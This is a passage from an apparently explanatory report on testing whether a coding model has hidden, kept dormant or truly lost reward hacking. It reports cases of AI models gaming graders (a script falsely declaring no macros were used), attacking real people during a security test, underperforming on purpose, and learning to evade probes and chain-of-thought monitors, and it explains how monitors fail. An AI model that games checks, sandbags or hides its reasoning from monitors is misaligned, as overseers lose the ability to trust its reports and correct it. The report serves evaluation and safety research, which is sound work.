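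The researchers also made control directions from pairs unrelated to the question, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. They subtracted each direction at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical size of an activation in the middle layer. This was about the largest scale they could use without getting strange outputs. Then they repeated an automated audit, in which another model plays out scenarios that might tempt the target to misbehave.

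Suppressing the test-related directions made the model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more. Most of the increase was in cooperating with harmful requests from users. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The control directions had smaller effects or none distinguishable from chance. Even with its test recognition suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

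So recognizing tests probably did suppress some misbehavior, but not a large amount. Another possible explanation is that the direction separating "this is a test" from "this is real" also carries general wariness. A less wary model would help more people with harmful requests even if it had never thought about tests. Misuse rose most, which fits either explanation. The researchers ran the experiment on an early version of the model, so the size of the effects may differ in the released version.

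#### Reading the recognition without changing it

Most other evidence about unspoken test recognition comes from tools that translate activations into short verbal descriptions. In the Mythos Preview audits, one such tool, combined with a check of the text, found signs of test recognition, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. It found signs of test recognition in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside Anthropic.

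In one transcript similar to the coding example, the model had to complete a task without macros, used them anyway, and put the line No_macro_used=True at the top of its script. Its reasoning never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions of its activations included a "trick" aimed at automated checks. Anthropic says it did not test whether this hidden reasoning about a grader affected what the model wrote. It could have done so with a swap or a removal at those positions.

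The readings can't replace that test, because a model that recognizes an artificial situation can evidently behave well or badly. In some transcripts described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model internally treated the situation as an evaluation, never mentioned this, and behaved well. In others, it treated the situation as fake and as a chance to take an unauthorized action, and took it.

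Anthropic reported that test recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. An automated investigator read the model's internal states, and a judge model decided whether they were connected to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little idea of the direction or size of the change in behavior. The objection is sound, because a judge can find a plausible link between a thought and an action, but only a second measurement with the thought suppressed would show whether the action depended on it.

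XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, an outside tester, disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in AISI's tests because they were better trained or because they were better at recognizing tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, had the same problem with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, these versions recognized tests so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments.

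Misbehavior still counts even if the model's stated reason is that the situation seemed unreal. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the AISI security test it was taking. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 security incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a belief that the targets were simulated can't explain all of the attacks.

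### When the intervention changes the mechanism

All these experiments rely on the assumption that a model works the same way during an intervention as it does when left alone. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that it sometimes doesn't.

Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, add two three-digit numbers step by step in its chain of thought. In each of 256 calculations with the same format, they changed a digit in a written step, for example changing 511 + 30 to 611 + 30, and recorded whether the model's next number followed the change. On average, it did so only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original answer about half the time. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the model often ignored its own written steps.

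The researchers then made the same kind of change inside the model, swapping in activations from the altered version one layer at a time. For one of the addition steps, swaps in layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model's answer follow the altered number. Swaps in earlier or later layers mostly left the original answer unchanged. Late swaps probably fail because the number is already determined by then. Kang and colleagues suggest that early swaps fail because the model detects the inconsistency and takes its answer from somewhere else.

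To test this, they controlled the model's attention, which determines how much information each position draws from earlier ones. They recorded attention patterns from unaltered calculations and forced the model to use the same patterns on altered ones. If the model normally avoids a suspicious number by shifting its attention elsewhere, forcing these patterns should make it follow the altered number more often, and it did. The model had therefore relied on its unaltered written steps more than the first experiment suggested, because altering the steps made the model rely on them less.

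Earlier studies found that when researchers disable a model's usual components, backup components can take over and do the same job, so the output stays the same. Here a single wrong digit was enough to trigger the switch, which changed whether the written reasoning accurately described how the model got its answer. The task was simple addition, which the model may be able to do without writing anything down, and most other steps showed the pattern less clearly. On harder problems, the model may have fewer other ways to reach the answer.

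For the coding model, then, removing a cheating direction at one early layer could leave the cheating rate unchanged even if the model normally uses that direction. To check for this, an evaluator can repeat the removal at several layers and refit the probe afterward to see whether later layers have restored the information. Using more than one kind of intervention also helps. If removing the direction, steering against it and swapping in activations from an honest run all lower the cheating rate by similar amounts, the drop is much less likely to be a side effect of any one method.

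## What a loss of capability does and does not reveal

If hiding a behavior makes a model worse at difficult tasks, an evaluator could notice the decline by comparing test scores, without finding the right layer or direction inside the model.

A model that hides a behavior has to carry it out without its text or activations triggering the monitor. A hard task involves many intermediate results, which the model must hold in its activations or write down. If a penalty discourages some ways of storing them, the model has less room to compute and may make more mistakes. A simple behavior needs so little computation that the model may do it as well as before. The loss of capability also depends on the monitor, since one linear probe constrains a single direction out of perhaps 4,096 at one layer, while many probes across many layers leave the model fewer alternatives.

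In experiments, evading monitors has sometimes reduced a model's capability and sometimes barely affected it. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that a model wrote incorrect database queries more often when its activations also had to evade monitors. Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, found that models could learn to evade some probes and still give harmful answers of usable quality, although the two goals traded off during training. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, found that a model trained to evade probes lost at most 3.4 points on general benchmarks. The choice of task may explain part of the difference. A database query with one wrong condition returns the wrong rows, but a harmful answer can be vague and still count as harmful. General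 benchmarks mostly test abilities that the penalty for detection did not target.

### Controls for the cost of training

For the coding model, the evaluator would measure:

- the share of new problems it solves with the loophole closed, so that cheats do not count as successes;
- its scores on general benchmarks;
- the variety of its outputs, such as the number of different approaches in ten programs for the same problem;
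- the length of its written reasoning.

The correctness and variety of a model's answers can change independently. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, for example, a very weak KL penalty led to answers that all followed one template, and a test of correctness could miss that loss of variety.

A drop from the starting model's scores could come from any part of the training, so the evaluator needs two comparison models. One goes through the same training without the monitor. The other is trained with a penalty of the same size for something unrelated to cheating. If the real monitor reads text, the unrelated penalty could apply to reasoning that uses the word "we". If the real monitor is a probe, the penalty could use a probe for a harmless property, such as long variable names. The unrelated penalty should apply to about as many outputs at the start of training as the real monitor flags, and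 be about as easy to avoid.

These invented results show why the unrelated penalty is needed.

| Measure | No monitor | Unrelated penalty | Cheating monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems solved, loophole closed | 62% | 54% | 52% |
| General benchmark score | 71% | 69% | 69% |
| Different approaches in ten programs | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Length of reasoning, in tokens | 1,800 | 1,250 | 1,200 |

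The monitored model's success rate is 10 points lower than that of the model trained without a monitor, but most of this drop is not evidence of hiding. The unrelated penalty alone lowered success by 8 points, so only 2 points are specific to the cheating monitor. Any penalty can have this effect, because the model now earns reward for avoiding flags as well as for solving problems, and the easiest way to avoid flags may be to write less.

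Even the remaining 2-point gap may be due to chance. With 400 problems per model, the 95% interval around the difference is about ±7 points. The evaluator would need nearly 10,000 problems per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 54% to 52%. If the model with the unrelated penalty had solved 61% instead of 54%, the gap would be 9 points, with an interval of about 2 to 16.

Success also varies between training runs. If its standard deviation across seeds is 4 points, the interval around the difference in average success is about ±9 points with three runs of each kind and about ±4 with ten.

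Both comparison models can still learn to cheat, and a model that cheats gets less practice at solving problems. A monitored model that really stopped cheating could therefore solve more problems than either of them, and this gain could mask damage from the penalty. Comparing the monitored model with one trained with the loophole closed, as Wong and colleagues did, would help reveal that damage.

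### Benchmarks that hardly change

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, general benchmarks did not distinguish models that stayed harmful from models that really improved. The researchers tracked general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following while training models against harmfulness probes. Average performance stayed roughly constant both with frozen probes, which left the models harmful, and with updated probes, which made them much less harmful. For closer study, they chose only training steps that kept at least 95% of the original average, so those later comparisons could not have shown a large loss.

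The benchmarks also missed real damage, since none of them tested the harmful requests to which the trained models often replied with disrupted text.

A model can also lose capability when there is no monitor to evade. For comparison, the researchers trained Mistral with DPO on pairs of safe and harmful answers, without a probe. Its general knowledge score fell from 56% to 53%, and its mathematics score fell from 39% to 36%. An evaluator who saw the same drop in a monitored model would have no reason to attribute it to hiding.

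### Which tasks need written reasoning

With a text monitor, a model should lose capability mainly on tasks where it has to write its steps out because, as Korbak and colleagues noted, they do not fit into one pass through the network. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, set an upper limit on how much fits. They break a model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, and count the operations in the longest series between one readable token and the next. Adding four numbers takes two operations in series, because the model can add both pairs at the same time and then add the results.

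The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 has a calculated upper limit of 11,662 operations in series in one pass through the network. Doubling the length of the text would raise that limit by only 20. But each token the model writes starts another pass, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 1,000 passes in a row. Because 11,662 is an upper limit, the model may need to write out its reasoning even for tasks that require far fewer operations in series.

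This argument is weaker for designs that feed a model's activations back into it, since such a model can compute for longer without writing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar measure has grown slowly in open-weight models, mostly in line with the number of layers, but that these designs could raise it greatly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found no confirmed use of these designs in a frontier model by mid-October 2026. News reports had suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops its computation in a related way, but OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this.

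Whatever its design, Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates that Astra can solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes without written reasoning. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, greater depth probably does not explain most of the improvement.

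The improvement is uneven. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives Astra's accuracy on many tasks when it had to answer at once.

| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 15% |

The low scores are on puzzles where each entry limits the others, so a solver usually has to try something, check it and go back. A model that had to leave these steps out of its reasoning should get noticeably worse at such puzzles but not at arithmetic, which doesn't require them.

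The length of a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show how much of the model's work it records. Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points when the researchers added 500 counting numbers to the prompt as filler. The numbers held no information about the problem, but they gave the model more positions at which to compute.

Shorter reasoning is also an unreliable sign of hiding. OpenAI reports that monitors can infer less from Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra writes less, and that much of the gap closes when their reasoning is equally long. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning. So an evaluator who finds that a monitored model's reasoning became shorter has to check whether the comparison models' reasoning did too.

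Astra's need to reason in writing still limits what it can hide. OpenAI's tests suggest that the model cannot conceal reasoning that a task requires. But as models do more without written reasoning, they will be able to hide more behaviors without a loss of capability that an evaluator could detect.

### A hard task with an easy cheat

A task may require written reasoning even though the unwanted behavior does not. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with a difficult diagnosis task. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model, made to answer at once, gave the correct diagnosis with a probability below 0.01. They then removed one fact about the patient and measured how much less often the model was right after reasoning:

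minimum share of correct answers influenced by the fact = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

If the model is right 50% of the time with a given fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least 0.10/0.50 = 20% of the correct answers. Among correct answers that needed reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical detail at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The model may have needed to write out other parts of the diagnosis but been able to take the patient's sex into account without mentioning it.

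The same can happen in coding. On a hard problem, a monitored model could leave a hardcoded answer out of its written reasoning while still writing out the steps it needs for the rest of the program. Hiding a cheat is more likely to reduce capability when the cheat itself takes many steps, such as working out how an unfamiliar grader calculates its score. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a behavior takes enough consecutive steps of its own, but they did not test such a case.

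To find out whether a cheat needs written steps, the evaluator can take a model known to use it and have it write its program with no reasoning. If the cheat still works, hiding it from a text monitor should not make the model worse at it. If the cheat fails in all of about 300 attempts, its success rate without reasoning is probably below 1%, and a model that hides its reasoning should have trouble with it.

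### Explaining a cost

If the monitored coding model solves clearly fewer problems than the model with the unrelated penalty, hiding its cheating may be impairing its other work. But training that removed the cheating could have the same effect. For example, a model that has learned to avoid hardcoded answers may also leave out special cases that an honest program needs. If the loophole is open during the test, giving up cheating lowers the pass rate by itself, which is why Zhou and Tao looked at the share of passing programs that were honest. The drop could also be ordinary training damage if the unrelated penalty was weaker or easier to avoid than the monitor.

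Knowing which problems the loss affects helps somewhat. The evaluator can sort the test problems by whether the starting model solves them without writing out steps. A loss on both kinds suggests general damage, while a loss only on problems that need written steps suggests that the penalty made the reasoning less useful. But the reasoning can also become less useful in a model that has stopped cheating. For example, the monitor may have flagged honest notes about the visible tests, so the model stopped writing them and now makes more mistakes.

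A loss of capability is easier to interpret when it affects the cheating itself. If the monitored model still attempts a complicated cheat but succeeds less often than the unmonitored one, the monitor has probably made cheating harder. But the labeled attempts already show that the behavior continues, so the lower success rate mainly indicates how much harm the hidden behavior can still do.

Finding no loss of capability is evidence against hiding only if the behavior needs a lot of computation, the monitor restricted that computation, and the test was large enough to detect a loss. Hardcoding an expected output needs almost no computation, so the coding model could cheat as often as before and still match its comparison models on every measure.

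## Combining the results into a judgment

The evaluator of the coding model may now have a cheating rate, a relearning curve, an AUROC from a fresh probe and a small drop in test scores, and these may support different conclusions. The table lists common patterns, where "control" means a comparison model that never cheated.

| Best reading | Direct measurement | Relearning | Fresh probes | Interventions | Cost | Next test |
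|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Cheating continues | Not needed | Often high on the model's own programs | Removing a direction may lower cheating | Any | Count cheats by kind of task, to see where users would meet them |
| Hidden, but only outside tests | No cheating in tests | Often fast | Flag programs from ordinary use | Suppressing test recognition raises cheating | Any | Label programs from ordinary use |
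| Dormant | No cheating | Much faster than the control | Any | Steering revives cheating at a lower strength than in the control | Any | Look for prompts that revive it without retraining |
| Concept kept, behavior gone (dormant or lost) | No cheating | Not yet run | High on supplied programs, as in the control | Not yet run | Little or none | Relearning, with a control |
| Lost | No cheating in a large, varied sample | As slow as the control with several training sets | Same as the control | Steering needs the same strength as in the control | Same as the control | Measure again in a setting no earlier test used |
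| General damage | Less cheating, but fewer honest solutions too | Slow even for harmless habits | Any | Small changes break the programs | Large | Compare the honest share of passing programs |
| Undetermined | No cheating, but few samples | Fast in both models | Wide interval | Steering creates cheating in both models | Within chance | Try the checks on a model known to cheat |

Direct measurement outranks the other columns when it finds something, since one confirmed cheat rules out loss.

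A new result can also move a model to a different row. The Llama models trained with updated probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fitted the "concept kept" row until harmless fine-tuning revived the behavior, which put them in the dormant row.

### How much a clean test is worth

Many real results fit none of these rows neatly, and then it helps to work with odds. Leaving dormant behavior aside for the moment,

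odds of hiding after a result = odds before × P(result | hidden) / P(result | lost)

The probabilities in this example are assumptions. Suppose that, based on the training record, the evaluator thinks the model is equally likely to have hidden the behavior or lost it, and that 300 labeled programs contain no cheats. A model that has lost the behavior always gives this result. A model that still cheats in 5% of its programs gives it with probability 0.95^300, or about 1 in 5 million, so the test seems decisive.

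But suppose a model that hides its cheating has a 30% chance of recognizing the test and behaving well throughout. For n programs,

P(no cheats | hidden) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95^n

This can never fall below 0.3, so the evidence against hiding is at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3 to 1, and the chance of hiding is at least 0.3/1.3, or about 23%.

| Clean programs | Chance of hiding if the model never recognizes the test | Chance of hiding with a 30% chance of recognition |
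|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 26% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | 25% |
| 300 | 0.00002% | 23% |
| 3,000 | practically zero | 23% |

The starting odds still matter. If the training record had suggested odds of 4 to 1 in favor of hiding, the probability of hiding after the same 300 clean programs would be 55%. With starting odds of 1 to 4, it would be 7%.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes a protection system that handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. This gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, if the test demands are typical of real ones. If the assessor is only 99% sure that they are, the doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%. More test demands can reduce only the original 1%, because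 the rest is doubt about whether the demands are typical.

The cap of 3.3 to 1 assumes that the model recognizes either the whole test or none of it. If it recognized a random 30% of prompts and cheated in 5% of the others, 300 clean programs would count more than 40,000 to 1 against hiding. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that recognition varies from prompt to prompt. The cap is realistic when something common to every prompt reveals that it is a test, such as a set of tools that no real user has. In that case, varying the setup helps more than adding programs.

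Nobody knows the right value for the 30%. It combines the chance that the model recognizes the test with the chance that it then behaves well, for example 0.6 × 0.5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that these two vary independently, so measuring recognition alone is not enough. Recognition is also hard to measure, because asking a model afterward whether a conversation was a test does not show whether it recognized the test while answering. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which the institute also ran tasks from real use in its test environment. This helps show whether models recognize the test from its tasks or from its environment. Until better measurements exist, it is best to try several values. Replacing the 30% with 10% would give a 9% chance of hiding, and replacing it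 with 60% would give 38%.

A long run of clean results can even lower confidence. In an example from Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), 17,921 tests without a failure reduce an expert's confidence in a system from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the expert begins to suspect that the procedure for spotting failures is broken. Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs, but the coding evaluator could easily face a similar case. If the label normally flags 1 in 200 honest programs by mistake, it should produce about 15 false alarms in 3,000 programs. Finding none would suggest that the labeling script has stopped working.

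The same formula applies to a probe's alarms, but we can't put an AUROC into it directly. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts. Dividing 56.8% by 2% would overstate the evidence from an alarm, at 28 to 1, because the first rate is per transcript and the second is per turn. If an honest transcript had ten turns and false alarms were independent, about 18% of honest transcripts would contain one, so an alarm would be evidence of deception at only about 3 to 1. The absence of an alarm would be evidence of honesty at less than 2 to 1.

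### Checks that fail together

Suppose the evaluator adds a second check, which also has a 30% chance of missing a hidden behavior. If it fails independently of the first, both miss the behavior with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and two clean results lower the chance that the behavior is hidden to about 8%. If it fails in exactly the same cases as the first, the second clean result adds no evidence.

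| Chance that the second check fails when the first has failed | Chance that both fail | Chance of hiding after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 9% | 8% |
| 60% | 18% | 15% |
| 100% (same cases) | 30% | 23% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood's calculations show the same effect. In one example, a single argument gives 81% confidence in a safety claim. Adding a second argument of the same strength raises this to 89.1% if the two arguments' assumptions are no more likely to be false together than if they were independent. Confidence rises only to 85.5% if the assumptions are partly linked, and it stays at 81% if they always fail together.

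*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes a rule of accumulating evidence from independent sources but averaging evidence from dependent ones. Two independent clean results worth 3.3 to 1 each combine to about 11 to 1. If the checks always fail in the same cases, the total stays at 3.3 to 1.

Listing what could make each check miss the behavior can reveal failures the checks share. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, did this for seven methods of making AI systems safe and seven conditions under which they might fail, and found that many of the methods shared weaknesses. A rough list for the coding model might look like this.

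| Check | The model recognizes the test | The label misses the cheat | The model cheats only in untested settings | The evaluator reads the wrong layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement in tests | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unaffected |
| Fresh probe on programs from tests | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Relearning | May fail | May fail | May fail | Unaffected |
| Steering | May fail | Fails | May fail | Fails |
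| Capability cost | May fail | Unaffected | May fail | Unaffected |
| Labeling programs from ordinary use | Mostly unaffected | Fails | May fail | Unaffected |

When a direct measurement finds no sign of the behavior, a new probe fitted to the test programs is a poor second check, because anything that makes the measurement miss the behavior will make the probe miss it too. Labeling programs from ordinary use is a better check, especially with a different kind of label.

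Changing the judge may not make the labels independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. Using a second team doesn't guarantee independence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a historical study of physicists, who were overconfident about the values of physical constants for more than a century despite checking one another's work.

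Several probes may also amount to a single check. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) fitted separate probes for different kinds of deception. Scores from six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Probes fitted to the same examples at the same layer would probably correlate at least as strongly. Shared data can also mislead if all the test prompts have the same format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that a probe for test recognition may be detecting the prompt's format.

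Shared failures can cause false alarms too. In the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, one team trained an honest model to overuse double negatives, which made its transcripts look suspicious and triggered the deception probes. The investigators put the chance that this model was underperforming at 92%. They gave the other two honest models 91% and 95%, but gave Cedar, which was underperforming, 25%.

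After retraining, the investigators raised their probability that Cedar was underperforming from 25% to 96%. That moves the odds from 1:3 to 24:1, which treats the new results as 72 times likelier from an underperforming model than from an honest one. The conclusion was correct, but the game did not provide enough evidence for so large a ratio, because retraining had also improved some honest models. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate error rates. Converting a change of opinion into odds like this quickly shows how much weight an evaluator has put on a result.

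### Behavioral and internal evidence

A probe or an intervention may suggest that a model is hiding a behavior even when nobody has seen it cheat. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that such evidence is unlikely to persuade enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model. He imagines a method that reads a model's internal states and indicates that a proposed action would have very bad consequences, in a way unlikely to be an accident. People examine the action, hear an explanation and still cannot see what is wrong with it. He expects decision-makers would not act on the finding, even if the method had strong support in theory and experiment. By contrast, anyone can run and check a program that returns stored answers.

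Greenblatt thinks internal methods can still help find inputs on which a model misbehaves and support one explanation of a bad act over another. They can also lead a developer's own staff to take more precautions, or trigger commitments the developer made in advance. But he warns against searching too hard for damning inputs, because enough searching might make any model look bad.

The case for internal evidence is strongest when behavioral tests may find nothing. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at FAR.AI, describes a model that the team trained to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics. The model convincingly denied having this goal unless the prompt contained a password, so someone who only questioned it might never get an admission. The team argues that lying selectively and consistently probably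 requires the model to represent both the truth and the fact that it is deceiving, and that a probe could read those representations. The team acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well probes work on kinds of data they were not fitted to.

Some behaviors are also too dangerous or too rare to trigger. An evaluator cannot give a model real access to a power grid to see whether the model would sabotage it. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 outputs, the evaluator would need about 300,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior. An evaluator who waits for a visible act could therefore miss the behavior until it harms users.

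The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Greenblatt's claim is about persuading others and FAR.AI's is about detection. In the comments on *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, the researcher Rohin Shah replied that a good enough probe gives investigators a place to start. Once it fires, they can look for behavior that confirms or refutes the alarm. For the coding model, this means running the flagged programs on unseen tests. Another commenter compared internal evidence to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes treat patients based on such recordings alone, because earlier cases have linked certain patterns to illness.

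That comparison suggests that when nobody can trigger the behavior, an evaluator using an internal method should first show that it detects related visible behavior, and record its false-alarm rate. An alarm can then justify precautions that are easy to reverse, such as more human review, while the evaluator looks for visible evidence. The absence of an alarm deserves less weight, because the evaluator may have looked in the wrong place. The discussion of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* makes a similar point, that proving a model contains no machinery for deception seems extremely hard.

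### Wording the verdict

No set of tests can support a verdict such as "training removed reward hacking." *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that if a model's behavior can depend on signs that it is being tested, a finite set of tests cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when tested. The tests can only bound the model's behavior under the conditions they covered.

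The verdict should therefore state the behavior, the test conditions, the upper limit on how often the behavior occurs, and the attempts made to revive it. These examples use invented results.

| Verdict | Wording the evidence could support |
|---|---|
| Hidden | "The model hardcoded outputs in 12 of 128 programs (95% interval 5% to 16%). The training monitor flagged none of the 12." |
| Dormant | "The model hardcoded outputs in 1% of programs on new Python problems. After retraining on 20 cheating programs, it did so in 50%. A model that never had the habit needed 400." |
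| Lost, within limits | "The model hardcoded no outputs in 3,000 new Python problems with the production tools (95% upper limit 0.1%). Retraining on up to 400 cheating programs, in three formats, revived the habit no faster than in a model that never had it. Other languages remain untested." |
| Undetermined | "The model hardcoded no outputs in 300 test programs, but it often wrote that it was being tested. Programs from ordinary use remain unlabeled." |

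The evaluator should also report the probability of hiding with the assumptions behind it, such as "about an 8% chance of hiding, assuming even starting odds and two independent checks that each miss 30% of hidden cases." A reader who thinks the checks mostly miss the same cases can redo the calculation and get a figure closer to 23%.

Someone outside the evaluation should read the evidence before the evaluators report their verdict. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the investigators won only if they named the right models and a referee rated the legibility of their evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7. For the coding model, that evidence could include a few of the programs, with the inputs on which they fail.

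## Why a check weakens once it is optimized against

A clean result is strong evidence that a model has lost a behavior only if the check rarely misses models that still have it. Evaluators usually estimate this miss rate on models that were not trained or selected using the check. If a developer did use the check to train or select a model, the miss rate may be higher than estimated, which would make a clean result weaker evidence.

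### Discarding a failed model or training it to pass

A developer can run a test after training and throw away any model that fails, or build the test into training so that failing it lowers the model's reward. In 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott argued that these two uses have very different effects. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes his argument ("CoT" stands for chain of thought).

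Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. For the coding model, that would be one that has really stopped cheating. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 ideas, 10 give aligned models, of which 9 pass, and 90 give misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. The share of passing models that are aligned is

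0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

If a developer picks ideas at random, discards every failure and keeps the first model that passes, that model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, finding one that passes takes five or six training runs on average.

Now suppose the developer penalizes models during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass while staying misaligned. Training will probably produce that change before it makes the model aligned. All 90 misaligned models then pass along with the 10 aligned ones, so 10% of the passing models are aligned, the same share as without a test.

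The 10% is a prediction about what training will do. The 50% follows from the numbers, but only if the ideas succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that either 20% of the ideas work or none do, with equal probability. The average is still 10%, and a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass in either case. But 69% of passing models are aligned in the first case and none are in the second, so the overall chance that a passing model is aligned is about 35% rather than 50%.

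Discarding models that fail the test also achieves little when aligned models are very rare and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of passing models are aligned.

### When failures guide the next attempt

Developers rarely pick their next idea at random. They look at why a model failed, change the data or the settings, and test again. Some of these changes make models better, and others only make misaligned models more likely to pass. If q is the share of misaligned models that pass and nothing else changes,

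aligned share of passing models = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9q)

| Misaligned models that pass | All models that pass | Aligned share of passing models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 30% | 36% | 25% |
| 50% | 54% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

Once 90% of misaligned models pass, the test no longer separates them from aligned ones. But the developer sees only the middle column, where the pass rate keeps rising.

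Real improvement could produce the same rise. If the changes had made 55% of models aligned and left the test's error rates alone, 54% of models would also pass, but 92% of those would be aligned. A second test can distinguish the two cases if the developer has never used it and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would pass about 83% of the models that passed the first test if the improvement was real, and about 23% if it was not.

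### Selection without a penalty

A test can weaken even if a developer only uses it to choose between models. Suppose the coding model cheats in 5% of its programs throughout training, and the developer saves ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different stages. The developer labels 20 programs from each and releases a checkpoint that shows no cheats. Each checkpoint has a 36% chance of showing none, so the chance that at least one does is about 99%.

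Labeling new programs from the chosen checkpoint would correct for this luck. Another remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. With ten checkpoints, a 5% error rate becomes 0.5%, and ruling out a cheating rate of 5% takes 104 clean programs per checkpoint instead of 59. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who suggests extending the idea by giving models more scrutiny with each round of fine-tuning.

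Neither remedy helps if a checkpoint passed because the label misses its form of cheating, since the label will also miss it in new programs. Choosing penalties, learning rates or whole training methods by their test results weakens the check in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. It cites research showing that too much optimization against a flawed reward score can make results worse by a better standard. This happened both in training and when researchers only generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one.

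How far selection can go before it does harm depends on the test's errors. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting for high scores keeps helping if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the score. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection becomes useless and then harmful, because the top scores come mostly from errors. A perfect score for a model that cheats constantly is an error of this kind.

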